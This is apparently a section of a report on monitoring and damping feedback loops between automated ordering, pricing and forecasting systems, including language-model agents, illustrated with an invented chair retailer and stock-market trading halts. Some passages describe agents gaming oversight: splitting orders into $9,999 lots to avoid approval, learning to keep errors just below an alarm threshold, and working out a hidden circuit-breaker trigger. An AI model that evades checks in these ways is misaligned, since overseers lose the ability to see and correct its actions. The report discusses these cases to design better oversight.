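### The contact list in the AI Village

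The incidents at AWS and Knight involved conventional programs. The language-model agents that treated an invented list of 93 contacts as real because of an empty file were part of a public experiment called the AI Village.

The agents' error in the AI Village spread through a shared record, as the out-of-date plan did at AWS. The AWS record directly controlled where traffic went, whereas the AI Village file contained nothing and the agents supplied its meaning. The file was valid and recent, so a check for damaged or outdated data would not have flagged it.

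The false belief also reinforced itself. The agents began searching for the missing contacts because they believed the list existed, and each message about the search gave them more reason to believe it. The case is an anecdote from a demonstration with no customers, stock or prices, and it does not show how often agents in a company would do the same.

### From conventional automation to AI systems

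Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software that follows fixed rules, so it cannot show how often AI systems will disrupt each other or how much damage they will do. But it shows that the mechanisms from the mathematical models occur in real companies, and several of them depend on how systems are connected rather than on how they reach their decisions.

If a language-model agent orders 100 garden chairs, loses the connection before the supplier's confirmation arrives, and tries again, the retailer may have 200 chairs on the way. A better model might check for an existing order first, but only if it has access to a reliable list of open orders. An agent that approves a markdown using stock figures from the start of a long task can also act on outdated information, as the slow enactor at AWS did.

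Recovery may be harder with agents. Restarting the lease managers worked because it emptied their queues. An agent that keeps notes or shares documents with others can reread the same mistake after a restart, so engineers would also have to find and correct those files.

Knight's loss took 45 minutes and the AWS outage lasted less than 15 hours, while a loop between chair orders and markdowns could take months to do comparable harm. People would have more time to intervene, but no single day would look like an emergency, and there may be no clear moment when someone decides to investigate.

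### Why similar cases may go unreported

There is no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which AI systems for planning, pricing or ordering formed a harmful loop inside one company's ordinary business. Such cases may still be rare, as Reid and colleagues' conversations with companies suggest, but there are also good reasons to think companies would not report them.

Huang and colleagues found so many cloud failures partly because large providers have many paying customers who notice outages and demand explanations. The Knight case became public in such detail because the firm had broken a rule on controls for stock market access. A retailer's customers, by contrast, see only a discount or an empty shelf, and if the retailer buys too many chairs, the cost is usually hidden in its general figures for markdowns and unsold stock.

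A company may not recognise a feedback loop between its systems, because there may be no single fault for an engineer to record. Cloud engineers routinely investigate outages, yet even they gave metastable failures many different names, such as "retry storms" and "death spirals", before researchers described the common pattern. A retailer might record the same kind of loop as poor forecasting one year and a weak season the next.

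A company that understands the problem may still keep it private. A useful report would have to describe how the company sets prices, how much stock it holds and how customers respond to discounts, all of which would interest its competitors.

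## Proposals for monitoring linked systems

Monitoring can begin before anything goes wrong, with a list of which system reads which output. Overseers can then measure how the systems behave together, test how strongly they affect each other, and practise stepping in. Most of these steps apply established methods from software engineering, statistics and control theory to a new setting. The examples use the invented retailer, so they show how a method works but not how well it would perform in a real company. Published accuracy figures exist for one kind of tool, which traces failures in groups of language-model agents.

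### A register of links

A dependency register lists what each automated system reads and produces. An engineer can turn the list into a directed graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means the first affects the second. Any path along the arrows that returns to its starting point is a possible feedback loop.

For the retailer, the graph needs the four systems plus the stock and sales that connect them:

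| From | To | What carries the effect | In the data records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Ordering, pricing, capacity | Expected sales | Yes |
| Ordering | Capacity | Open orders | Yes |
| Capacity | Ordering | Available space | Yes |
| Stock | Ordering, pricing | Stock table | Yes |
| Sales | Forecast, stock | Till records | Yes |
| Ordering | Stock | Deliveries from suppliers | No |
| Stock | Sales | Empty shelves | No |
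| Pricing | Sales | Customers' response to prices | No |

A simple search repeatedly deletes any item that has no arrow coming in or none going out, since no loop can pass through it, until it can delete nothing more. With only the nine recorded arrows, the search deletes sales first because no arrow leads to it. Then no arrow leads to stock or the forecast, so it deletes them too, and it deletes pricing because no arrow leads out of it. Ordering and capacity remain, and each reads the other's output. The search finds the circular dependency that can deadlock over a new product, but it misses the loop that fills the warehouse with chairs.

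Data-lineage records, which trace data from one program or table to the next, miss that loop because part of it is not data. They show that the sales table comes from the tills, and that the stock table comes from the tills and the loading-dock scanners. They may also show that the tills read the price file, but they do not show that a lower price changes how much customers buy. Someone who knows the business has to add the last three arrows by hand. The search then cannot delete anything, and the graph contains nine loops instead of one. The longest runs from the forecast through capacity, ordering, stock, pricing and sales, and back to the forecast.

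A register that relies on what teams declare will also miss systems that use an output without its owners' knowledge. Access logs can reveal these systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that companies give overseers an interaction graph, which shows how information actually flows between agents. Such a graph would include exchanges that nobody declared, but it would still leave out links that pass through customers or shelves. Neither kind of graph shows how strong a loop is, so the loops found still have to be measured.

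### Measurements across systems

A company that owns every stage of its supply chain can measure amplification at each stage by dividing order variance by demand variance. The alarm threshold has to reflect the ordering rule. For an order-up-to rule with a three-week lead time and a six-week average, the simple model predicts a ratio of 2.5, so an alarm set at 1 would sound constantly. The company also has to keep the measuring period the same, because longer periods can hide amplification.

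When a pricing system is part of the loop, the ratio of order variance to sales variance can fall even though orders are no steadier. Suppose orders have a variance of 400 and sales a variance of 100, which gives a ratio of 4. If markdowns then raise the variance of sales to 200 while the variance of orders stays at 400, the ratio falls to 2. Sales in shops with fixed prices would be a better basis for comparison.

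Another measure is how often a decision undoes part of the one before, as when a price rise follows soon after a cut. If an order alternates between 80 and 120 chairs, every change reverses the last. But a high rate of reversals does not prove there is a loop, because even in a series of unrelated random numbers, about two-thirds of the changes reverse the previous one. A slow swing can also have a lower rate than random noise, since a ten-week oscillation changes direction only twice per cycle.

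To find slow swings, an analyst can compare a series with a copy of itself shifted by several weeks. If orders swing every ten weeks, busy weeks line up with busy weeks at a shift of ten, and with quiet weeks at a shift of five. In the delay models, an ordering rule that ignores goods on the way tends to produce swings about every ten weeks if orders take three weeks to arrive. A ten-week cycle in such a system therefore suggests a loop, while a 52-week cycle suggests a seasonal pattern. A year of records contains only about five ten-week cycles, so this method works better as a periodic check than as an early warning.

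The company should also measure how much a language-model agent's decisions vary on identical inputs. It can give the agent the same day's figures 20 times, without acting on the answers, and record the spread. It should repeat the test after every update, because a reworded prompt or a new tool effectively creates a different agent, as Reid and colleagues point out in their 2025 report. Agents that give similar answers on one day may still produce different results over a season, because small differences can grow from week to week, as they did in the Beer Game. The company therefore also needs to simulate the whole chain repeatedly.

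Researchers have calculated variance ratios from company records and measured the spread between runs of simulated supply chains. They did this to understand past behaviour, and did not test whether either measure would have warned an overseer in time.

### An alarm on growing peaks

When the ordering and pricing systems each corrected 60% of the same stock error, stock swung from 100 chairs over target to 140 under, then to 191 over. Each peak error was about 1.4 times the last. An alarm could record the largest error in each swing above or below target and go off when two in a row are each at least 20% larger than the one before.

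The shortage of 140 in week 3 is the first such increase, and the surplus of 191 in week 6 is the second, so the alarm goes off in week 6. If nobody intervenes, the next peaks are a shortage of 255 in week 9 and a surplus of 333 in week 12. An alarm with a simple limit of 250 chairs would not have gone off until week 9. When only the ordering system is running, the peaks shrink from 100 to 44 to 17, and the growth alarm does not go off.

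Random variation can also produce growing peaks. If the sizes of three successive peaks are unrelated, all six possible orders are equally likely, so the peaks rise one time in six. A retailer with 6,000 products could expect about 1,000 such sequences for every three peaks. Waiting for four rising peaks would cut this to 250, and five to 50, but each extra peak takes about three more weeks. The 20% margin and ignoring peaks below a minimum size both remove some of these false alarms.

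Seasons and promotions also cause false alarms. A retailer may build up a surplus of garden chairs in March, run short in June and have an even larger surplus in September, without any feedback loop between its systems. Measuring stock error against a target that allows for the season and planned promotions would prevent many of these false alarms.

However, the promotion calendar must exclude the pricing system's own markdowns. Otherwise, the target will allow for the swings that the alarm is supposed to detect. A seasonal pattern estimated from past years can cause the same problem if the loop was already running in those years.

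### Probing the strength of a loop

An engineer has to change something on purpose to find out how strongly one system affects another. Control engineers often do this with machines by adding a small random signal to an input and measuring the response. Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random, which applies the same idea to machine learning.

Suppose each shop sells about 100 chairs a week at $20, with a standard deviation of 20 chairs, and a $1 difference in price changes weekly sales by 10 chairs. Each week, the retailer randomly sets the price in each shop at either $19.50 or $20.50. Eight shops over eight weeks provide about 32 weekly results at each price. The difference in average sales then has a 95% margin of error of about 10 chairs, which is as large as the effect. With 100 shops over 16 weeks, the margin shrinks to about 2 chairs.

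The retailer would then know that a one-dollar price change shifts sales by 8 to 12 chairs. If its pricing rule takes off 5 cents for each extra chair ordered, the loop gain is between 0.4 and 0.6, safely below 1. If the rule takes off 12 cents, the gain is between 0.96 and 1.44, so even this large test cannot show whether the plans will run away. Probes are therefore better at confirming a wide safety margin than at judging a loop close to the limit.

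Hold-out shops, which the retailer keeps out of automatic pricing, allow a broader comparison. If stock levels swing in the automated shops but not in the others, pricing is probably part of the cause. The comparison fails if the two groups affect each other. Hold-out shops that share a warehouse with automated ones will also run short when the warehouse does, and their customers may travel to a nearby automated shop with lower prices. A whole region with its own warehouse would be a more isolated hold-out group, but few companies have many such regions to compare.

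The retailer can also freeze one system while another keeps running. If it returns prices to normal after the surplus of 191 and lets only the ordering system correct the error, the next peaks are a shortage of 78 in week 10 and then a surplus of 28. The freeze has to last about four weeks for the smaller shortage to show. After two weeks the retailer still has a surplus of 45, which could also occur if the swings were growing.

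Freezing the ordering system's corrections instead would calm the stock too, so a successful freeze does not show that the frozen system is faulty.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Before releasing a new system, a team often replays past data through it and checks its decisions. This cannot show feedback because the new decisions do not change the past data.

Suppose the retailer has used only the ordering system and wants to add automatic pricing. Its records show stock errors of 100, 100, 40, −20, −44, −32 and −6. In a replay of these records, the pricing system first cuts prices by enough to sell 60, 60 and 24 extra chairs, then raises them by enough to sell 12, 26, 19 and 3 fewer. These corrections match the recorded errors and shrink with them, so the team approves the system. In use, however, the price changes would alter the stock, and the errors would grow to −140 and 191.

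A closed-loop simulation avoids this problem by feeding every decision back into a model of stock and customers, which then supplies the next week's inputs. Its result depends on how accurate that model is. If the simulated customers respond half as strongly to prices as real ones, the two systems together seem to correct 90% of the error, and the swings die out. With real customers they correct 120%, so a company that relied on the simulation would release an unstable pair.

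If the simulated customers instead respond twice as strongly as real ones, the company may reject a pricing system that would have worked. Running the simulation with a range of customer responses would show how sensitive the result is to the estimate. In this example, the pair is stable only if the pricing system corrects less than 40% of the error.

Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before release. They recommend simulating the whole system, with the agents set up exactly as the company will use them, and then testing it in a sandbox that has realistic conditions but is cut off from the real business. The next stages are a limited pilot with extra human supervision and then full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage disagree with those of the stage before, the company should find out why before it continues. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra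 supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear later, and that none of these practices is mature.

One of their invented examples closely resembles the case of the chair retailer. A forecasting agent notices a viral trend and predicts a 300% rise in demand for retro games consoles. The stock agent orders enough consoles to meet the demand expected at current prices. The pricing agent then raises prices by 250%, so the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying. In the proposed test, each agent records what it expects the others to do before it acts, and the testers compare these predictions with what happens in many simulated runs. The test could reveal, for example, that the stock agent expected a price cut.

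In another example, a stock agent is judged on keeping products available and a cash agent on keeping cash out of unsold stock. The cash agent delays purchases, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating several months of such purchases and recording the company's profit alongside each agent's score.

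They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences from the real business. A 2% failure rate and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 10%. This works poorly for failures that never appear in the simulation. If the simulated customers respond too weakly for the loop to become unstable, the measured rate is zero, and no safety factor will raise it. Even with a perfect simulator, a hundred runs without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

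*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds tests that deliberately cause faults, such as late responses, contradictory results or an agent that stops working. Testers check whether the whole system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers. Tests with late responses are especially useful for finding loops that a longer delay would make unstable.

### Controls for overseers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes several ways to help overseers follow and correct systems already in use. It presents these as options that each company should weigh, and reports no trials of its controls for reviewers.

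Most proposals rely on an execution-chain log, which records every action, handoff, change of state and intermediate result, along with the relevant context. Each running copy of an agent has its own permanent identifier, so investigators can tell apart two copies of the same model. The log should also include what an agent inferred from each message, since a misunderstanding may not be visible in the message itself.

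Structured handoffs replace free text between agents with a form that has fixed fields. In the study's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until the chatbot asked the traveller. A form with a field for discounts might also have prevented the green car problem. A form would not have stopped the retailer's ordering and pricing systems from overcorrecting, because both had accurate figures.

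The study recommends limiting how many decisions each person checks, to prevent reviewer overload. If each decision takes 30 seconds and a reviewer spends six hours a day on checks, the limit is 720 decisions a day, so 5,000 daily price changes would require seven reviewers. The company would monitor how long decisions wait for review, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the load is too high, the company can add reviewers, pause less important agents or slow the system down.

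Slowing the system down could destabilise it, a risk that the study does not discuss. An approval queue adds delay to every loop that passes through it, and one extra week of delay was enough to destabilise the ordering rule that ignored goods in transit and corrected half of each shortage.

The study also suggests sending only risky decisions to people and letting automatic rules approve small, reversible ones. This saves a lot of time, but a markdown on garden chairs is small and reversible, and so is each order that follows it. The rules could therefore approve the whole loop without anyone seeing it. Reviewers would also need to see a summary of the past few months' decisions for each product.

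A company can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting faults among the decisions they check. It can then compare how many they catch at normal speed with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. If they find 45 of 50 faults without time pressure but only 30 in a normal week, the workload is probably part of the problem. Most planted faults would be single bad decisions, so to test whether reviewers notice feedback loops, the company would have to plant a series of decisions that are each reasonable on their own but together produce growing swings.

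In a reconstruction test, reviewers take a finished piece of work and explain what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The company measures their accuracy, speed and confidence, and counts the handoffs they missed. At the retailer, reviewers could try to explain a simulated surplus of chairs whose cause the testers already know.

The study advises against using monitoring results to train the agents, because this could teach them to avoid detection. An ordering agent rewarded for not setting off an alarm might learn to keep each peak just below the threshold, much as the stock agent kept its orders at $9,999.

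### Whether the Gradient Institute addresses oscillation

Neither Gradient Institute report explains how to monitor oscillation among a single company's systems. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues lists "dynamical instability" as a source of risk, meaning that stable patterns can suddenly break down as agents adapt to each other. Its advice on simulation would still help to find oscillation, since it includes watching behaviour over time and checking whether small changes in the set-up have large effects.

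*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explicitly mentions oscillation only among agents that belong to several organisations. Its chapter on single organisations describes feedback loops as a cause of gradual drift in agents' beliefs or their understanding of their task. For shared markets, the paper recommends monitoring how closely the actions of many agents move together. A single company could do this more easily because it already holds all the records.

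### Tools that trace failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed automating failure attribution, the search through logs for the origin of a failure. It introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Given the log of a failed run, a tool must identify the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred.

*AgenTracer* (2025) tested several general-purpose language models on this benchmark. The table shows how often four of them were right when they had no correct run for comparison.

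| Model | Right agent, hand-built systems | Right step, hand-built systems | Right agent, automatically generated systems | Right step, automatically generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 60% | 14% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 3% | 60% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 7% | 65% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 7% | 57% | 26% |

The models often identified the right agent but rarely the right step. Qwen3-Coder's 14% on the hand-built systems is only eight of 58 runs. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *AgenTracer* also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model for this task.

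Later benchmarks are larger and have more reliable labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted one controlled error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed, so it does not test whether a tool could predict a failure while keeping false alarms within a set limit. An overseer needs such predictions to stop a loop early.

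These benchmarks are also based on the assumption that a failure has one decisive step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three of them, in which every failed run has exactly one such step and one responsible agent. Real runs can contain several errors. *CatchBench* cites another collection, TRAIL, in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of nearly six per run.

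The chair loop has no decisive step. If the pricing system had skipped the price cut that contributed to the shortage of 140 in week 3, the shortage would have been only 80, but the next peaks would have been 107, 140 and 180. Skipping the cut would have delayed the growth by about six weeks without stopping it. A tool that has to choose one step will therefore pick out a decision that did not cause the problem on its own.

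*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) addresses part of this difficulty by allowing several steps to cause a failure together. Its method learns only from successful runs, so it does not need people to label errors. This would suit a retailer with years of ordinary records and few documented failures. But the ordering and pricing systems correct 60% of the stock error in both good and bad months, so their individual decisions may always look normal. The method would be more likely to work if it also had the stock levels and could compare several weeks at a time.

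## Limits, damping and circuit breakers

When an overseer suspects that a loop is out of control, the company can limit the size or speed of its systems' decisions, change the rules so that the loop settles, or suspend one or more systems. These responses can affect the same loop very differently.

### The same swing under different responses

When the ordering and pricing systems each corrected 60% of the same stock error, stock went from 100 chairs over target to 20 under and then 140 under, before rising to 191 over in week 6. The table shows what happens if the company responds in that week. A suspended system returns to its normal orders or prices. Each response also applies to corrections that have not yet taken effect.

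| Response | Week 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 129 | −101 | −255 | −134 | 172 | 333 | 127 |
| Cap each correction at 30 chairs | 191 | 131 | 71 | 11 | −49 | −62 | −4 | 56 |
| Cut each share from 0.6 to 0.4 | 191 | 150 | −3 | −123 | −120 | −22 | 74 | 92 |
| Suspend pricing only | 191 | 160 | 45 | −51 | −78 | −47 | −1 | 28 |
| Suspend both | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 |

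The caps stop the swing from growing, but it continues at about 60 chairs above and below the target for as long as the systems run. With caps in place from the start, the peaks would have been between 60 and 70 chairs. The lasting swing is as large as the two caps combined, so caps of 10 chairs each would reduce it to 20. But the systems would then need about ten weeks to clear the surplus of 191 chairs. And if weekly sales rose by 30 chairs, the systems could cover only 20 of the extra chairs each week, so the shortage would grow by 10 a week until the forecast caught up.

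If each system corrects 40% of the error instead of 60%, the swings die out, because together the two systems correct 80% of the error instead of 120%. Suspending the pricing system makes the swings die out faster, because the ordering system alone corrects 60%.

In this example, suspending both systems leaves the surplus where it was. Doing so in week 2 would have left a shortage of only 20 chairs, so the timing matters a great deal. If the company suspends only the pricing system, the swings die out no matter when it does so.

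The company also has to decide what the ordering system does while it is suspended. Suppose customers normally buy 150 chairs a week. If the system places no orders, the surplus of 191 becomes a shortage of 109 within two weeks. If it returns to normal orders, the surplus stays at 191, and a buyer can clear it by skipping one week's order and cutting the next by 41.

### Damping

Damping makes each correction smaller relative to the error, so that every swing is smaller than the last. With a delay of one week, the two systems do not overshoot at all if their combined correction is no more than a quarter of the error. With a correction of one quarter, the surplus of 191 falls to 53 by week 10 and 18 by week 12.

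Heavily damped systems respond weakly to lasting changes. If sales run 10 chairs a week above the forecast, the shortage settles at 40 chairs when the systems correct 25% of it each week, and at about 13 when they correct 80%. A company can accept the larger shortage if its forecast soon adjusts to the higher sales.

Damping also has to allow for systems that the company adds later. If the capacity system starts moving chairs between warehouses to correct another 40% of the error, the total returns to 120% and the swings grow again. The company could cap the total and give a new system a share only by reducing another system's share.

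A language-model agent has no setting for what fraction of a needed correction it makes, but a separate program could carry out only two-thirds of each correction the agent proposes. If the agent learns from its results, it may begin to propose corrections one and a half times as large to offset the reduction, just as buyers over-order when they expect a supplier to ration goods.

### Dead bands, thresholds and waiting times

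A dead band is a range of small errors that a system ignores. It prevents pointless price changes and small orders, but it does not stabilise an unstable loop once the error leaves that range. If the ordering and pricing systems ignore errors of up to 50 chairs, a surplus of 40 stays at 40, but a surplus of 100 leads to peaks of 140, 196 and 274. These peaks are slightly larger than they would be without the dead band, because the systems leave some errors uncorrected as stock passes through the target.

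Separate thresholds for starting and stopping an action can prevent a system from repeatedly reversing its decision. In the earlier example, a single threshold of 100 chairs kept the price switching between $18 and $22, because orders rose to 120 at the lower price and fell to 80 at the higher one.

Suppose the system now raises the price only when the order exceeds 130 and lowers it only when the order falls below 70. The price then stays at $18 when the order is 120 and at $22 when the order is 80. Thresholds of 110 and 90 would not prevent the price changes, because orders of 120 and 80 lie outside them. The gap between the thresholds has to be wide enough to contain the change in orders that a price change causes.

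A minimum time between changes gives each decision time to show its effect. If the price must stay the same for four weeks, it still alternates between $22 and $18, but more slowly. The minimum also prevents the company from quickly reversing a mistake, so an overseer needs a way to override the minimum.

Waiting between decisions is different from delaying the effect of each decision. For markets that several organisations share, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow and dampen feedback loops. These delays give people time to intervene but, like an approval queue, they can destabilise a loop. With shares of 0.4, the retailer's swings die out if corrections take effect one week late but grow if they take effect two weeks late. If the retailer added such a delay, it would also have to make the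 corrections smaller.

### One system in charge

The company can also let only one system control a given quantity. At the retailer, the ordering system could be the only one that corrects the stock error, while the pricing system reacts to something else, such as how long a chair has gone unsold. Stock would then behave as it does with pricing suspended, but the retailer could still use markdowns.

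The disadvantage is that cutting orders reduces stock only as fast as customers buy it. With sales of 150 chairs a week, a surplus of 600 takes four weeks to clear even with no new orders. If the company wants to clear the surplus in two weeks, it could make the ordering system responsible for 300 of the chairs and the pricing system responsible for the other 300. The two systems would then not both correct the same error.

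Giving one system sole charge of a decision does not remove every loop between the systems. Markdowns on old chairs still raise sales, and the forecasting system may wrongly count those sales as new demand.

A joint optimiser chooses orders and prices together. It can account for a planned markdown when it decides how many chairs to order, so it does not correct the same surplus twice. Joint control saved energy in the server experiment by Heo and colleagues.

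A joint optimiser has a much larger problem to solve than separate systems do. If the retailer considers 50 order quantities, 20 prices and 10 amounts of floor space for a product, separate systems check 80 options in total, while a joint system has 10,000 combinations. Better search methods avoid trying them all, but the departments still have to agree on how much an empty shelf costs compared with a markdown.

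A joint optimiser can also oscillate if its model of customers is wrong. If it uses price alone to clear a surplus of 100 chairs and customers respond twice as strongly as it predicts, the retailer ends up 100 short. Raising the price to correct the shortage then overshoots in the same way and brings the surplus back.

A joint optimiser is also a single point of failure. If a separate pricing system stops, the ordering system can carry on, but if the joint optimiser stops, the retailer needs a fallback for every decision at once. Giving one system sole charge of a decision is less efficient in theory than joint optimisation, but easier to understand and repair. It may therefore suit a retailer that is unsure how its customers respond to prices.

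### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker protects a program that depends on another service. It is named after an electrical switch, and its open and closed states follow the logic of an electrical circuit, which carries current only when closed.

- **Closed:** requests go through normally while the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** when there are too many failures, for example 10 of the last 20 requests, the breaker stops sending requests. The program uses a fallback, such as a stored answer.
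- **Half-open:** after a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again.

The open state also gives the struggling service a rest from repeated requests, which sustain many of the overloads that Huang and colleagues describe.

A circuit breaker for ordering and pricing needs a trigger other than failed requests, because both systems may be running without any. It also has to wait much longer for results, since a price change or an order can take weeks to show its full effect.

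| State | What happens to chair orders and prices |
|---|---|
| Closed | Both systems run while the breaker follows the stock error |
| Open | Prices return to normal and the ordering system carries on alone |
| Half-open | The pricing system resumes at half strength for a few products |
| Closed again | Both systems run under rules that keep the loop stable |

The trigger could combine the alarm on growing peaks with a fixed limit for sudden errors. It should measure the stock that both systems affect, not each system's own performance score.

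The breaker suspends pricing first because the company can restore normal prices quickly and the ordering system can then correct the error. If the ordering system also has to stop, the company can replace it with a simple order-up-to rule that has a fixed target and counts all open orders. This rule clears the surplus, whereas a return to normal orders does not.

The breaker should alert a named person with the authority to act. It should also alert the owners of both systems and the warehouse staff, whose workload will change. The alert should state which system is suspended, which fallback is running and who decides on the restart. A message to a large group is not enough, as Knight Capital's unread e-mails show.

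During the half-open stage, the pricing system corrects 30% of the error instead of 60%. The pricing and ordering systems together then correct 90%, so the swings die out slowly. The trial should last at least six weeks, or about one full swing, and it needs a stock error large enough to test the response. If stock is close to the target, the trial will look successful because there is hardly anything to correct.

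An ordinary software breaker gives a fault elsewhere time to clear, but the retailer has no such fault. If the company restores both systems to their old settings, the swings will return and the breaker will keep opening and closing. The company should therefore change the rules if the breaker trips repeatedly.

Whether a pause helps depends on whether the fault can pass during it. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market hit by a period of erroneous orders. A price limit moves extreme orders to the edge of the permitted range, while a halt blocks all orders for a set time. The erroneous period continues during the halt, so some of it passes while nobody can trade. The retailer's faulty combination of rules would not expire during a pause.

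### Fallbacks and restarts that cause new problems

A fallback can be out of date. Some programs repeat their last valid decision when they lose contact with another system. In week 6, the ordering system buys about 115 fewer chairs than normal because of the surplus of 191. If the fallback repeats that order every week while prices are normal, the retailer is about 150 chairs short three weeks later. Using last year's average can be just as bad if the breaker opens at the end of summer and the fallback keeps buying garden chairs at June's rate. Every fallback therefore needs an expiry date and a check against current stock.

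Corrections can also build up while a system is suspended. Suppose the retailer is 100 chairs short, and every week the suspended system adds a request for 60 more chairs to a queue. If the company releases four weeks of requests at once, 240 chairs arrive and the shortage becomes a surplus of 140. A related problem in control engineering is windup, in which a controller keeps adding up an error while something blocks its output. The company should delete the queue and have the system calculate a new order from current stock and open orders.

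Sales during the suspension reflect the fallback's prices and stock levels, so the company should mark those weeks in the records before any system retrains on them.

Finally, one breaker can trip another. Suppose markdowns have raised weekly chair sales from 150 to 210. When the pricing breaker restores normal prices, sales drop by 29%. A breaker on the forecasting system that is set to open at any fall above 25% then sends last year's forecast to the ordering system. The resulting orders may look so unusual that a third breaker stops them. The retailer has then suspended three systems when it could have solved the problem by suspending one.

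A shared list of open circuit breakers would let the other systems recognise when a change is deliberate. The company could also fix the order in which it suspends systems and require a person to approve the second suspension.

### Evidence from stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, so they provide much more evidence about how they work than businesses with linked AI systems do. US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the broader S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

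The thresholds have been hard to set. The first ones, in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, equal to 12% and 19% at the time. By October 1997 the first threshold was 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5%. A fall of that size on 27 October stopped trading for half an hour. The index reached the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market for the day. A retailer with a fixed limit of 250 chairs would face the same problem as its sales grew.

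The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, so the market-wide breaker did not trigger.

The current market-wide trading halts were first used in March 2020, on four days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that they calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 shares resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon fluctuated less.

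The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was partly judging its own system. In its summary, the group compares the calmer prices after the halts to those of January 2020. The detailed analysis supports this comparison mainly for exchange-traded products such as index funds. But more generally, price fluctuations settled at the level of the other turbulent weeks that spring. The index fell further after every halt, and nobody can observe what it would have done without one.

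The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) also reports that share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the March 2020 halts. By contrast, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that China's market-wide halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

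The prospect of a trading halt may help cause the price fall that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) explains that traders who fear being unable to sell later may rush to place orders at worse prices. However, the paper supports the opposite, a cooling-off effect, in China.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives good theoretical reasons to expect a magnet effect. In its model, investors know that trading may be halted. As the market approaches the threshold for a halt, prices fluctuate much more and trading increases, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions.

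*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 find the effect and 12 do not. Most concern single shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Evidence of the effect is stronger for shares than for futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date.

The count does not settle the dispute, because bad news could have made a share fall just as quickly without a limit. Researchers therefore have to compare the actual fall with an estimate of what would have happened without the limit. Sifat and Mohamad also point out that many early studies used only end-of-day prices, which cannot show whether traders hurried in the last few minutes before a price reached its limit.

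The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about 20% because it had no data. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These cases show that the thresholds do not always pull prices in, but not whether selling sped up before the four halts. WFE studied this more directly and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

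Two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceilings' pull on prices increased six-fold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

A circuit breaker's side effects may depend on what triggers it. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by the size of price fluctuations causes fewer side effects than one triggered by the price level. An alarm on growing swings in stock levels has a similar advantage over a fixed stock limit, although nobody has tested whether it would discourage a rush.

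### What carries over to ordering and pricing

A magnet effect requires someone or something to anticipate the halt and act before it. People and learning agents can do this, but a fixed ordering rule that does not use the breaker's threshold as an input cannot. For example, if a retailer freezes orders when its warehouse is 90% full, a buyer who sees it reach 85% may order early to avoid missing out, which fills the warehouse sooner.

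For shared resources, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding the trigger from the participants so their agents cannot exploit it. A single company could keep the threshold out of its agents' instructions but show it to overseers. An agent that learns from experience might still work out roughly where the threshold is.

The March 2020 results on trading halts are weak evidence of whether suspending an ordering system would work. A trading halt stops trading in the market it is meant to calm, but customers keep buying chairs while an ordering system is suspended. Traders can also use a halt to reconsider, whereas a program with a fixed rule will do the same thing after a 15-minute pause as before it.

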